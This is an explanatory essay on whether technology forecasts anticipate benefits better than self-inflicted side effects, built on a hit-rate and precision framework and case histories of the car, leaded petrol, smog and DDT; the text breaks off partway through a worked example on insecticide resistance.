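# Do technology forecasts foresee benefits better than self-inflicted side effects?

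## What does it mean to foresee a technology's side effects?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a new technology will do, how soon, and on what scale. Companies use it to decide what to build, and governments use it to decide what to fund or restrict. The related field of technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's effects on society, especially the unintended, indirect or delayed ones. Writers on both subjects often say that forecasters see what a technology is for but miss the damage its ordinary use will do. If they are right, this matters for policy on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), which relies on forecasts of both benefit and harm.

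People who make this observation usually quote the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who wrote in 1953 that predicting an automobile in 1880 was easy, but that it was "very hard to predict a traffic problem". The source is probably "Social Science Fiction", his essay in the collection *Modern science fiction, its meaning and its future* (1953). O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, compares the remark with two similar later ones. The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. The editor Gardner Dozois wrote in 1972 that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in cinema, but almost none could predict how the drive-in would change teenage sexual behaviour.

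Heinlein and Dozois complain that writers predict devices but miss their social consequences, welcome or unwelcome, and their examples are not plainly harms. Today's version of the complaint is narrower and more accusing. An opinion piece in Education Week (2017) argued that the inventors of television, mobile devices and social media never considered shortened attention spans or rising obesity among children. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* calls technology companies notoriously poor at anticipating the unintended consequences of their products. The article was prompted by *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), which proposes simulating future technologies in controlled experiments and measuring how people behave with them, early enough to guide regulation.

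According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, people usually foresee an innovation's benefits, which are tangible, arrive soon and go to particular buyers and sellers. The harms are more often "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective".

The popular claim that forecasts foresee benefits better than side effects combines the idea that indirect effects are hard to foresee with the idea that harms are harder to foresee than benefits. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* Education Week cites, classified an innovation's consequences as desirable or undesirable, direct or indirect, and anticipated or unanticipated. Desirable effects need not be direct or anticipated, though the popular claim assumes they are. For example, The New World points out that the bicycle advanced women's rights, which was an indirect benefit. A fairer test would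 compare indirect benefits with indirect harms, rather than a car's obvious use with its remotest harm.

Even the "easy" half of Asimov's remark is doubtful. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent Americans to describe life a century later. The US Federal Highway Administration reproduces a list of their answers, including one that electric carriages would replace horses and another that the trolley railway would cure overcrowding in cities. The agency concludes that none of them predicted the future of the automobile and the highway "even remotely", which seems a little harsh given the prediction about electric carriages.

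### Which harms count

A side effect is a consequence of a technology other than the one people adopted it for, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The reference entry *Unintended Consequences* describes side effects as additional, *unanticipated* effects, and many people use the term that way. But if side effects must be unanticipated, forecasters miss all of them by definition, and we can't test how well forecasters foresee them.

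A self-inflicted side effect is a harm that adopters bring on themselves or their society by using a technology as intended. A traffic jam is a typical example because the drivers who cause it are using their cars as intended. Three other kinds of harm are easy to confuse with self-inflicted side effects.

- In an attack, an adversary sets out to do damage, as when a criminal locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom.
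- In misuse, somebody deliberately turns a tool against the purpose that justified it. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, give the example of deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, which have helped to spread disinformation.
- In an accident, something breaks or somebody blunders, as at the Chernobyl nuclear reactor in 1986.

Self-inflicted side effects can kill far more people than an accident. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the deaths from Chernobyl at roughly 35 soon after the explosion, with about 4,000 more projected from radiation-induced cancers. In the United States, respiratory illness caused by coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010, according to the same paper. These deaths came from the smoke that power stations emitted every year while working normally.

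Some cases are borderline. A single car crash is an accident, but a country's annual toll of crashes is regular enough for an actuary to price, so it counts as a side effect of driving. Fake news and bullying, which Education Week lists alongside shortened attention spans, are mostly misuse because someone intends them. The distinction matters because foreseeing misuse requires imagining what bad actors might do, while foreseeing a self-inflicted side effect requires guessing what happens when millions of ordinary people do something individually harmless at once.

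### Unintended, unanticipated, uncontrollable

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the paper from which most later discussion derives. Merton used *unanticipated* for outcomes that nobody foresaw. Later writers shifted to *unintended*, which means only that nobody was aiming at the outcome. Do and colleagues explain that an unanticipated consequence is always unintended, because people cannot aim at what they have not thought of, but an unintended consequence may be fully expected. A surgeon, for example, expects an operation to leave a scar but does not intend it.

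Treating "unintended" as a synonym for "unforeseen" makes a harm that somebody knowingly accepted look like bad luck. Do and colleagues quote two critics, Parvin and Pollock, who argue that this loose usage lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". So evidence that a company did not intend a harm does not show that forecasting failed.

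Side effects can also go unforeseen because nobody looks for them, as a study by Do and colleagues suggests. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the consequences of the researchers' own inventions. The researchers generally called the question important but rarely considered it. They had no set method for doing so, and academic life rewarded quick progress and publications. The sample is small, and the interviews did not test how well the researchers would have forecast consequences if they had tried.

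The other well-known idea in this field is the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is still easy to control, people cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The consequences are hard to foresee because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once many people have bought it and rearranged their lives around it. Control is harder by then because firms, workers and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

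Collingridge set a high standard for foresight, which was knowing enough "to warrant controlling" a technology. The dilemma can hold even if someone described the harm accurately at the start, so long as the description was not enough to justify a decision. It also does not compare harms with benefits, which may be just as hard to know early. Genus and Stirling stress the remedies in Collingridge's book, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing paths that people can correct when they turn out badly. All of these make a wrong forecast less harmful.

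The dilemma also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology often does its damage through old mechanisms. An unfamiliar factory process, for example, still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists know the effects of both. On that account, harm is hard to foresee when its mechanism is new or when it depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, as it does with traffic and social media.

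### Four meanings of "foreseen"

When one historian writes that a harm was foreseen and another that it came as a shock, both may be right, because they mean different things by "foreseen". This section distinguishes four levels of foresight.

1. *Said.* Somebody published a statement of the specific harm before it was widespread. This is an early warning. "No good will come of it" does not qualify.
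2. *Heard.* The warning reached the people who were deciding whether and how to adopt the technology.
3. *Sized.* The forecast was about right on how large the harm would be and when it would arrive.
4. *Acted on.* Somebody with the power to do so changed course because of it.

The forum post *Asimov on science fiction* summarises a 1965 essay in which Asimov invented a story that a writer of 1880 might have published, called "Crunch!", about a man who spends the whole day looking for somewhere to park. Had the story existed, its warning would have counted as *said*. It would have been *heard* only if people planning streets read satirical fiction and took it seriously. It would not have been *sized*, because it gave no number of cars and no date. It would have been *acted on* if some city had set aside land for parking.

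The levels are not strictly ordered. A government can act on a warning that gets the size of the harm badly wrong, and an excellent estimate can go unread in a journal. *Said* is also easy to satisfy, because so much is written about any prominent invention that a patient searcher will find someone who mentioned nearly any harm or benefit. A comparison therefore has to use the same level for both. If one obscure doctor warned of a harm while the whole industry expected the benefit, the two were not equally foreseen.

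### Hits, misses and false alarms

The levels describe a single forecast. To judge a forecaster or a whole profession of forecasters, we have to count hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is an outcome that somebody forecast and that occurred. A miss is an outcome that occurred but nobody forecast. A false alarm is a forecast outcome that never occurred. False alarms include benefits, such as the cure for overcrowding that the trolley was supposed to bring.

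- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses): the share of real outcomes that the forecaster had forecast.
- Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms): the share of forecasts that came true.

Suppose an engineer publishes a book about household robots, promising 40 benefits and warning of 5 harms. Thirty years later, a historian finds that the robots brought 10 notable benefits and 10 notable harms, and that the book included 8 of those benefits and 4 of those harms.

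| | Forecast | Occurred | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 80% | 20% |
| Harms | 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 40% | 80% |

The engineer's hit rate was twice as high for benefits as for harms, but precision was four times higher for harms. The hit rate for benefits was high because the engineer promised nearly everything. A critic who listed 60 harms, including 9 of the 10 that occurred, would have a hit rate of 90% and a precision of 15%, and a reader in the year of publication could not have told the 9 from the other 51. The claims that forecasters miss harms and that critics raise false alarms can both be true of the same book, because the first is about hit rate and the second is about precision.

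The counts are cruder than they look, because they give a trivial harm the same weight as a catastrophe, and a historian who splits "pollution" into five harms gets a different answer from one who counts it as a single harm. False alarms are also hard to count because, as Merton noted in 1936, a prophecy can defeat itself when people who fear an outcome take steps to prevent it. Nuclear power may be an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges the harm it has done to be "starkly at odds with the cataclysmic expectations", which makes the expectations a false alarm. Yet the article also credits the safety record to layers of redundant protection and close monitoring. To the extent that fear led to those precautions, the warning helped prevent the harm, and a simple tally counts it as an error because the harm didn't happen.

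### Two traps in judging old forecasts

Hindsight is one reason it is hard to judge whether a forecaster foresaw a side effect. Suppose a newspaper of 1895 had written that the new carriages would make the streets impossible. A reader who has sat in traffic would take this for a prediction of congestion, but the writer may have been thinking of frightened horses. Knowing the outcome makes vague warnings seem more specific than they were. It also makes officials look more foolish than they were, because the one warning that came true stands out now but was then one among many. The best protection is to decide what would count as a correct prediction before reading the forecast, and then to read whatever else the same person predicted.

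The other trap is choosing cases because they went wrong. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge worked mainly from nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, along with a history of the automobile. Those were the troubled technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, so a theory based on them was likely to make control look harder than it usually is.

The same caution applies to cars, pesticides, antibiotics and social media, the next four cases. They are famous partly for their harms and were not picked at random, so a technology that people feared but that proved harmless would not have made the list. These cases can show whether particular harms were *said*, *heard*, *sized* or *acted on*, and one good early warning is enough to refute the claim that nobody foresaw a given harm. Estimating how often warnings are false, or how often forecasters in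 general miss, requires larger collections of forecasts.

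## Did early forecasts of the car miss its harms?

Asimov's example of a hard prediction was traffic. The historian James J. Flink goes further in *The Car Culture*, arguing that Americans foresaw none of the long-range costs of mass car ownership. In his account, they did not expect cars, roads, repairs, insurance and accidents to cost more in total than any conceivable network of trolleys and railways, or exhaust to become a worse pollutant than horse manure. We can check this claim because journalists, car makers and at least one famous novelist published a great deal about the car between about 1895 and 1910.

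### What people expected of the car

Most of the early promises were about getting rid of the horse. Estimates of the manure that fell on New York each day run from 800,000 pounds, the low figure in The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*, to the three or four million that Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, gives for New York and Brooklyn together in 1880. The manure bred flies, which carried typhoid and infant diarrhoea. The historian Joel Tarr reports in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* that health officials in Rochester, New York, did the sum for their own city in 1900. Its 15,000 horses produced enough in a year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet and hatch 16 billion flies. Horses also bolted, kicked and fell, and in 1900 they and their vehicles killed 200 people in New York. (Morris also repeats the popular story that the London Times predicted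 in 1894 that manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep by 1950, but gives no source for it, so it is best left out of any count of false alarms.)

In 1899 a writer in Scientific American looked forward to "clean, dustless and odorless" streets, with rubber-tyred motor vehicles moving silently over them. The magazine also described motor vehicles as "always noiseless or nearly so", which Tarr finds hard to understand from anyone who had heard an early engine. The writer may have been thinking of steam or electric cars. American factories made 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam and 1,575 on electricity, according to Simanaitis Says (2013), so fewer than a quarter ran on petrol. A newspaper article of August 1899, *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, predicted that electric cars would displace every other kind and recharge at coin-operated plugs in the street. The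 forecast of quiet streets failed at least partly because petrol cars became dominant.

Enthusiasts expected lighter traffic too. In 1896 a writer in Scientific American argued that everything would move faster if cities tore up the streetcar rails, paved the street from kerb to kerb and let motor vehicles pass one another at will. A 1902 editorial in the magazine The Car, quoted in Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That*, put the improvement at "one hundred percent", because cars would save the space that horses took up and move faster.

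Harold Bolce made the most ambitious calculation in "The Horse Vs. Health", published in Appleton's Magazine in 1908. He claimed that 20,000 New Yorkers a year died of diseases spread by dust, most of it horse manure. He put a money value on their lives and added the cost of hospitals, street cleaning, slow deliveries and traffic jams. The total was about $100 million a year, which he considered the cost to New York of not banning the horse. As Tarr describes it, the calculation included what horses cost the city but not what motor vehicles would cost it, so it could not have revealed the car's side effects.

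Forecasts of how far the car would spread were bold and mostly right, though often early. Colonel Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted in 1900 that large cities would have more cars than horses within ten years. Cars were probably still far fewer in 1910, when the whole country had about 458,500 registered motor vehicles, since its cities had held at least three million horses in 1900. Pope was closer on street traffic, as New York counts first showed more cars than horses in 1912. Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies' Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* reproduces the magazine's December 1900 prediction that cars would replace horses by 2000. But a writer in Lippincott's Magazine thought Americans loved horses too much for the car to catch on widely.

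Many of the promised benefits arrived. American Heritage credits cars and motor trucks with cleaner streets, far fewer flies, cheaper and quicker delivery of goods, faster traffic at first, and an easier escape from crowded city centres. The promise of a car for every man took longer to fulfil. Annual sales rose from 4,192 in 1900 to 356,000 in 1912, but one association of manufacturers raised its average price from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905 because its members could sell every expensive car they built. Flink points out that the average owner did not drive enough to save money, so the claim that cars would make living cheaper was doubtful for years.

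Morris thinks replacing horses with cars was a good exchange, and calculates that horses killed New Yorkers in 1900 at a rate per person about 75% higher than cars did in 2003. This is a useful answer to nostalgia for the horse, but it compares horses near their peak with cars after a century of traffic rules and better engineering, and it skips the decades in between. He also says cars may do more total damage than horses did, because people now travel far more miles, even though cars do less damage per mile.

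### Road deaths and speeding

Road deaths were the first harm people saw. By the early 1900s newspapers were reporting accidents and printing editorials against speeding, and in September 1902 some Long Islanders incorporated a Protective Society to enforce the speed law. Their lawyer added that they had nothing against cars and that many of them owned one. Farmers complained that motorists frightened their animals and covered their crops with dust, yet the Grange, the national farmers' organisation, resolved in 1905 that the country must accept the automobile.

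Legislators did respond, though not for long. In 1902 only four states had special rules for cars. By 1906 most states had set limits of 20 to 25 miles an hour on the open road, which Flink considers the limit of safety on the narrow dirt roads of the time. The limits then loosened steadily as more voters bought cars. As late as 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to hold a licence, and in most places drivers could get one by post. European governments regulated how manufacturers built cars and checked that drivers were competent. Flink judges the European practice clearly safer, but he thinks the American one made cars cheaper.

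Enthusiasts countered that a car has no mind of its own. It would not take fright at an umbrella, and many people believed that it could stop from twenty miles an hour in less space than a carriage at a moderate trot. Revs Institute notes that horse-drawn carriages were still involved in 53% of accidents in Paris in 1903. This offers only limited reassurance about cars, because the other 47% involved no carriage at a time when cars were few.

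Almost everyone who warned about accidents blamed reckless drivers, and so treated the deaths as the result of misusing a good machine. But ordinary driving also turned out to kill people regularly. None of these early critics seems to have estimated how many people cars would kill once most families owned one.

### Congestion and the spread of suburbs

City streets were jammed before there were any cars in them. In 1885 the engineer Francis Greene counted 7,811 horse-drawn vehicles passing one corner of Broadway in a day, and national traffic counts more than doubled over the next twenty years. By 1900 it was easy to see that vehicles could block a street, but less clear whether cars would ease the congestion. Enthusiasts expected cars to clear the streets because each one took up half the length of a horse and carriage, turned more easily and moved faster. That reasoning holds only if the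 number of vehicles stays about the same, and the same enthusiasts predicted that it would grow. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile* describes swift vehicles darting along smooth thoroughfares in one paragraph and predicts a car for every man in the next.

The English novelist H. G. Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, came closest to a warning. He argued that widening streets would not cure congestion, because each new road created new "whirlpools of traffic" where it met the others, and "the wider the affluent arteries the more terrible the battle of the traffic". He was writing about the omnibuses, cabs and vans of London. For cars he foresaw special roads much like motorways, closed to horses and pedestrians, with separate lanes for each direction and bridges at the junctions. He didn't consider that these roads might jam too, and he thought congestion in city centres would ease as moving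 platforms carried people above or below the street. By 1969 a writer in National Geographic reported that new American roads "often become clogged the instant they open", a passage that the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Don't Blame the Future* reprints. Early forecasters knew enough to predict that roads built for cars would become congested, but few if any made the connection.

Wells did much better on the spread of cities. He assumed that hardly anyone will spend more than an hour travelling each way to work, which makes the radius of a city roughly the distance a person can cover in an hour:

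area of the city ≈ π × (speed × 1 hour)²

| Way of travelling | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 miles | about 200 square miles |
| At 30 miles an hour | 30 miles | about 2,800 square miles |
| At 100 miles an hour | 100 miles | about 31,000 square miles |

Wells expected the last of these radii, or something near it, by 2000, which would let a Londoner live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He was too optimistic about speed, but right that faster travel would spread the city out. He admits that he had once predicted the opposite. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, so he had assumed similar growth would continue and pictured vast tenements under roofed streets. He changed his mind when he asked what had made cities dense. The cause of the trend implied a different future from the one he got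 by extending it, which is a good reason to be wary of forecasts that only extend a trend.

He also liked what he foresaw. He imagined varied suburbs among woods and farms, and worried only briefly about ugly little streets and "a certain lack of solitude". Others were just as cheerful. According to Greg O.'s *The first Automobile Publication; The Horseless Age Part 3*, contributors to The Horseless Age, the first American car magazine, expected in 1896 that land far from the centre would rise in value and its new residents would live better. Flink quotes another early writer who pictured workers gliding home to little farms twenty or thirty miles from the factory.

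Forecasters therefore foresaw suburban sprawl, but as a benefit. They left out that people who live twenty miles from work, in places too thinly settled for a trolley line, have to keep paying for a car. Whether sprawl is a net harm is still partly a matter of taste, since many of the people who moved got the house and garden they wanted.

### Leaded petrol

Forecasters in 1900 could not have warned about lead in petrol, because it had not yet been added. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon stopped "knock", the premature burning of fuel that limited an engine's power. Warnings began before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that in 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime work on the compound as a possible weapon, wrote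 to the US Public Health Service. He called the compound a "serious menace to the public health" and thought that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this. Thomas Midgley, the company's chemist, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

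In October 1924, five men died within days at the Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead, some of them hallucinating and in straitjackets. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference of industry and public health experts, which met in Washington in May 1925 for less than seven hours.

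The critics there described what was coming quite precisely. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control exposure across a whole country when even strict factories could not prevent it. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that if leaded petrol were going to poison people, 27 months of public use should already have produced some cases. That test can't detect a poison that accumulates over many years. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, and he had privately told the Public Health Service that he shared some of the critics' concerns. Frank Howard, speaking for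 Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical scientists investigated leaded gasoline. In seven months they examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and in January 1926 they reported no good grounds for a ban. One member, Reed Hunt of Harvard, tentatively estimated the lead in street air from a test in Ethyl's own laboratory, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. When independent scientists measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated. The committee had said that wider use and longer exposure might lead to different findings, and had urged the government to keep studying the question. The Public Health Service never did, and for about forty years the industry paid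 for nearly all the research.

Industry also misled people about the alternatives. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a blend of petrol and 30% alcohol and praised it for preventing knock. But in April 1925 he told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to do so. Kovarik sees this as deliberate deceit, and the company papers he cites are hard to read any other way.

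By the mid-1970s cars were putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. The Nation (2000) estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead between 1927 and 1987. US surveys that began in 1976 provided some of the evidence that petrol was responsible. They found that average blood-lead levels fell closely in step with the use of lead in petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the health evidence.

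In hindsight, Henderson could look more accurate than he was. In 1924 he also told reporters that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue might release enough gas to cause mania in people along the street. The damage leaded petrol actually did was slower and much harder to see. Even so, he was right on the main points, and he made them in public, in front of the officials who could have stopped leaded petrol.

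### Smog and carbon dioxide

Early motorists knew that exhaust smelled. An American car maker named Leonard listed ten things to compare in steam, electric and petrol cars, which Simanaitis Says reproduces. Safety came first, and noise and smell came last. Wells complained of the "exasperating trail of stench" behind the motors of his day, but asked his readers to assume that engineers would soon get rid of it. Tests by the US Geological Survey and the navy in 1907 and 1908 found that alcohol burned without the smoke and bad smells of petrol. All of these observers were describing a nuisance near the car, and none of them predicted a brown haze over a whole city.

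Early forecasters could hardly have foreseen Los Angeles smog, because cars do not emit its main irritant, ozone. Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out where the smog came from. Exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and unburned petrol vapour. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins ordinary oxygen to make ozone, a gas that damages the lungs. Left alone, the nitric oxide would soon destroy the ozone. But petrol vapour also breaks down in sunlight, and its fragments use up the nitric oxide, so the ozone accumulates. An engineer in 1905 could have analysed tailpipe gas perfectly and found almost nothing to suggest that it would lead to ozone.

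Smog depends on the number of cars as much as on the chemistry. A single car can kill a pedestrian, so the first few thousand cars were enough to show that cars were dangerous. They would not have caused smog, because the wind would have dispersed their exhaust. Smog required many cars, strong sun and stagnant air, and Los Angeles was among the first cities to have all three. Congestion also depends on the number of cars, since an extra car delays nobody until the road is nearly full. The early years of a technology, when people are deciding whether to adopt it, therefore provide almost no evidence of harms like these.

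Once chemists understood smog, governments could act on it. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and from the mid-1970s manufacturers fitted catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. The U.S. Department of Transportation quotes a 2003 calculation that emissions from road vehicles had fallen by 77% since 1970, even though people were driving much more. Earlier, the Air Pollution Foundation, a research body that Kovarik calls "ostensibly independent", had reported that converters would be prohibitively expensive. Converters also helped to remove lead from fuel, because lead ruins the platinum in them. The Oxford Lead Symposium describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate it.

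In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He was thinking of coal rather than cars, expected the change to take thousands of years and later wrote that a warmer climate would be welcome. In 1965 scientific advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned that burning fossil fuels might change the climate noticeably by 2000, but governments did little about it for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes climate change and leaded petrol among its case studies, most of which concern warnings that nobody acted on in time. It also examines about 80 supposed false alarms.

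### How far people foresaw each harm

The table applies the four levels of foresight to each harm. "Partly" covers a good deal of judgement.

| Harm | Earliest warning found | Said | Heard | Sized | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths, speeding | Newspapers and anti-speed societies, by 1902 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: speed limits, soon looser |
| Congestion | Wells, 1902, on wider streets | Partly: not about cars | Unclear | No | No |
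| Suburban sprawl | The Horseless Age, 1896 | Yes, as a benefit | Yes | Partly, by Wells | No: people wanted it |
| Leaded petrol | Clark, 1922, privately; Henderson, 1924, in the press | Yes | Yes | No | Brief halt in 1925; phase-out from the 1970s |
| Smog | None before it appeared | No | No | No | From about 1970, after the harm |
| Carbon dioxide | Arrhenius, 1896, on coal | Yes, not about cars | By 1965 | Partly: too slow | Only after decades |

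Smog was the only harm that nobody foresaw, though almost nobody foresaw congestion. Flink is therefore mostly right about the harms of exhaust that people missed before 1910. His "no one" is too strong for road deaths, since his own account shows people protesting against them by 1902. Americans saw those deaths and tolerated them because they wanted cars. They also tolerated leaded petrol, but few had any say in it. A few companies and officials went ahead despite being warned, and most drivers never learned of the dispute.

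Forecasts of the car's benefits were better on the whole than forecasts of its harms, but some of them failed. Streets never became quiet, and traffic flowed freely only for a while. The forecasters had assumed that cars would replace horses roughly one for one in cities that otherwise stayed the same. That assumption was good enough to predict the end of manure and flies, but not what would happen when nearly every household owned a car. It led forecasters both to promise empty streets and to overlook traffic jams.

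## Were the harms of DDT and other pesticides foreseen?

DDT fits the popular claim less well than the car does. Entomologists described much of the damage in print before the American public could buy DDT. One of the worst forecasts about it predicted a benefit.

DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a synthetic insecticide. A German student first made it in 1874 and found no use for it. In 1939 Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, discovered that tiny amounts killed insects on contact and that a treated wall kept killing them for weeks. Geigy sent a sample to the United States in 1942, when the Allied armies were running short of pyrethrum, the plant extract they used against lice and mosquitoes.

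### The promised benefits

James Simmons, the US Army's head of preventive medicine, called the insecticide DDT "the War's greatest contribution to the future health of the world" in *How Magic Is DDT?* (1945). He was thinking of typhus, which lice carry, and malaria, which mosquitoes carry. DDT became famous mostly because of its use in Naples. Allied health teams dusted 1.3 million people in and around the city in January 1944, and a typhus epidemic had almost died out by March (*The Short-lived Miracle Of DDT*, Invention & Technology). The teams also used pyrethrum, and Anelli, Krupke and Prasad (2006), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, think that pyrethrum and other factors probably did more than DDT to stop the epidemic.

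The evidence on malaria is stronger. Annual cases on the Italian mainland fell from about 375,000 in 1946 to a few thousand by 1949, and those in Sri Lanka fell from 3 million in 1946 to 29 in 1964. In 1952 Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), estimated that DDT had saved about 5 million lives and prevented 100 million cases of insect-borne disease. He was answering DDT's critics and had a reason to estimate high, but a figure in the millions is plausible given how far malaria fell.

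Forecasts that DDT would wipe out insects did much worse. In 1947 Clay Lyle, president of the American Association of Economic Entomologists, announced that his profession had the knowledge and equipment to eradicate the house fly, cattle lice and several other insects. That November, New Zealand's Opotiki News reported in *Death to Flies* (1947) that the American fly might be virtually extinct within five years. An Iowa entomologist had found shops and restaurants free of flies all summer. Government scientists reasoned that if housewives' haphazard spraying could do this much, an organised programme would do far more, but the fly survived.

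Lyle left the pests of fields, orchards, gardens and forests out of his promise because entomologists could not yet be sure of attacking them on a large scale without greatly disturbing the balance of nature. That warning was sound, but he was more confident of the promise, which was false.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a similar hope for malaria. By 1966 its campaign had cleared the disease from regions with more than 600 million people. But *The Magnitude of the Resistance Problem* (Georghiou, 1986) quotes a WHO committee that concluded in 1976 that resistance was the main reason eradication had failed in many countries.

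### The warnings

The first warning about insecticide resistance came a generation before DDT. In 1913 A. L. Melander, an entomologist in Washington State, told fruit growers it was possible that "we are breeding the resistant insects", because each spraying killed the less hardy ones. He suggested changing sprays every 20 years or so, according to *Spray Resistant Insects*, a newspaper report of the address. *First 'Superinsect' Reported 100 Years Ago* (2014), in the trade magazine PCT, describes his evidence. Melander sprayed scale insects with sulphur-lime, a standard treatment that had worked very well elsewhere in the state. In Clarkston, 90% of them survived, and 74% survived a spray ten times stronger. He published the results in 1914 as "Can Insects Become Resistant to Sprays?"

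Warnings about DDT itself began while the armed forces still had nearly all of it. In February 1945 a special committee of Lyle's association reported that DDT would kill many useful insects and might create new problems. The committee added that DDT was poisonous to fish and frogs, and that scientists knew too little about its effects on plants, animals and soil.

Spraying an orchard with DDT can create a new pest problem by killing useful insects. Red mites feed on apple trees, and ladybird beetles eat the mites and keep them scarce. DDT kills the beetles but does little harm to the mites, so the mites multiply, and the grower has an outbreak of a pest that barely mattered before. Growers may then need a second chemical for the mites, and by 1950 the entomologist J. T. Griffiths was telling colleagues that this had happened in many cases. The target pest can also multiply after a spraying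 if some of it survives and its enemies do not.

In April 1945 the US Army and the Public Health Service jointly cautioned that dramatic reports had led the public to see DDT as a complete answer to insect-borne disease. They warned that spreading DDT over the countryside could kill beneficial insects, and that scientists still had much to learn about its effect on the balance of nature. The following month USDA entomologists sprayed a 1,200-acre oak forest in Pennsylvania with five pounds of DDT an acre. According to American Heritage's *The Deadly Dust*, all the gypsy moth caterpillars died within hours, and at least 4,000 birds died within eight days. Aphids then multiplied because the ladybirds that ate them were dead, and the forest kept its leaves only because heavy rain killed the aphids. Spraying a nearby wood with one pound an acre seemed to spare the birds but was still disastrous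 for aquatic life.

Several people made similar points that summer. In July, the Timaru Herald's *Dangers of DDT* (1945) reported an Australian entomologist's warning that DDT had killed the red mite's enemies on apple trees but left the mite unharmed. Rachel Carson, then a biologist and editor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, offered Reader's Digest an article about experiments on whether DDT might upset the balance of nature (Online Ethics Center, *Excerpt from Letter to Reader's Digest from Carson*). Another entomologist titled his paper *Could The Widespread Use Of DDT Be A Disaster?* (Strickland, 1945). The US government released DDT for general use on 31 August 1945.

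The most interesting early warning came in December, from the British insect physiologist Vincent Wigglesworth in an Atlantic Monthly article that Time magazine summarised. He described orchards "literally scarlet with red spiders" after spraying and fish that starved because DDT had killed the water insects they ate, and he said DDT would probably need "some extra strength one of these days". He still saw no cause for alarm, because chemicals had upset the balance of nature before. He correctly foresaw most of the mechanisms of harm but expected the total harm to be small.

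In 1947 another committee of the entomologists' association, on insects and conservation, was much more worried. It wrote that chemical control inevitably harms other forms of life, and that large-scale spraying with DDT was approaching "hazardous proportions". It said that spraying a forest could leave young birds without food and allow a worse outbreak of the pest, and that repeated mosquito spraying could seriously damage life in marshes. It also criticised many in its own profession for taking "a narrow and short time view". Anelli and colleagues remark that Carson could have written the report. The committee correctly predicted the kinds of harm, and published its forecasts in the journal that pest-control specialists read, but it did not say how many animals would die, or when.

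### The arithmetic of resistance

A simple calculation shows why resistance surprised people who had watched DDT work. Suppose a district has a million flies, 10 of which carry a gene that fully protects them from DDT. Spraying kills 99% of the others, leaving about 10,000 ordinary flies and the 10 resistant ones. If the survivors breed back to a million and the resistant share stays at 0.1%, there will be about 1,000 resistant flies before the next spraying.

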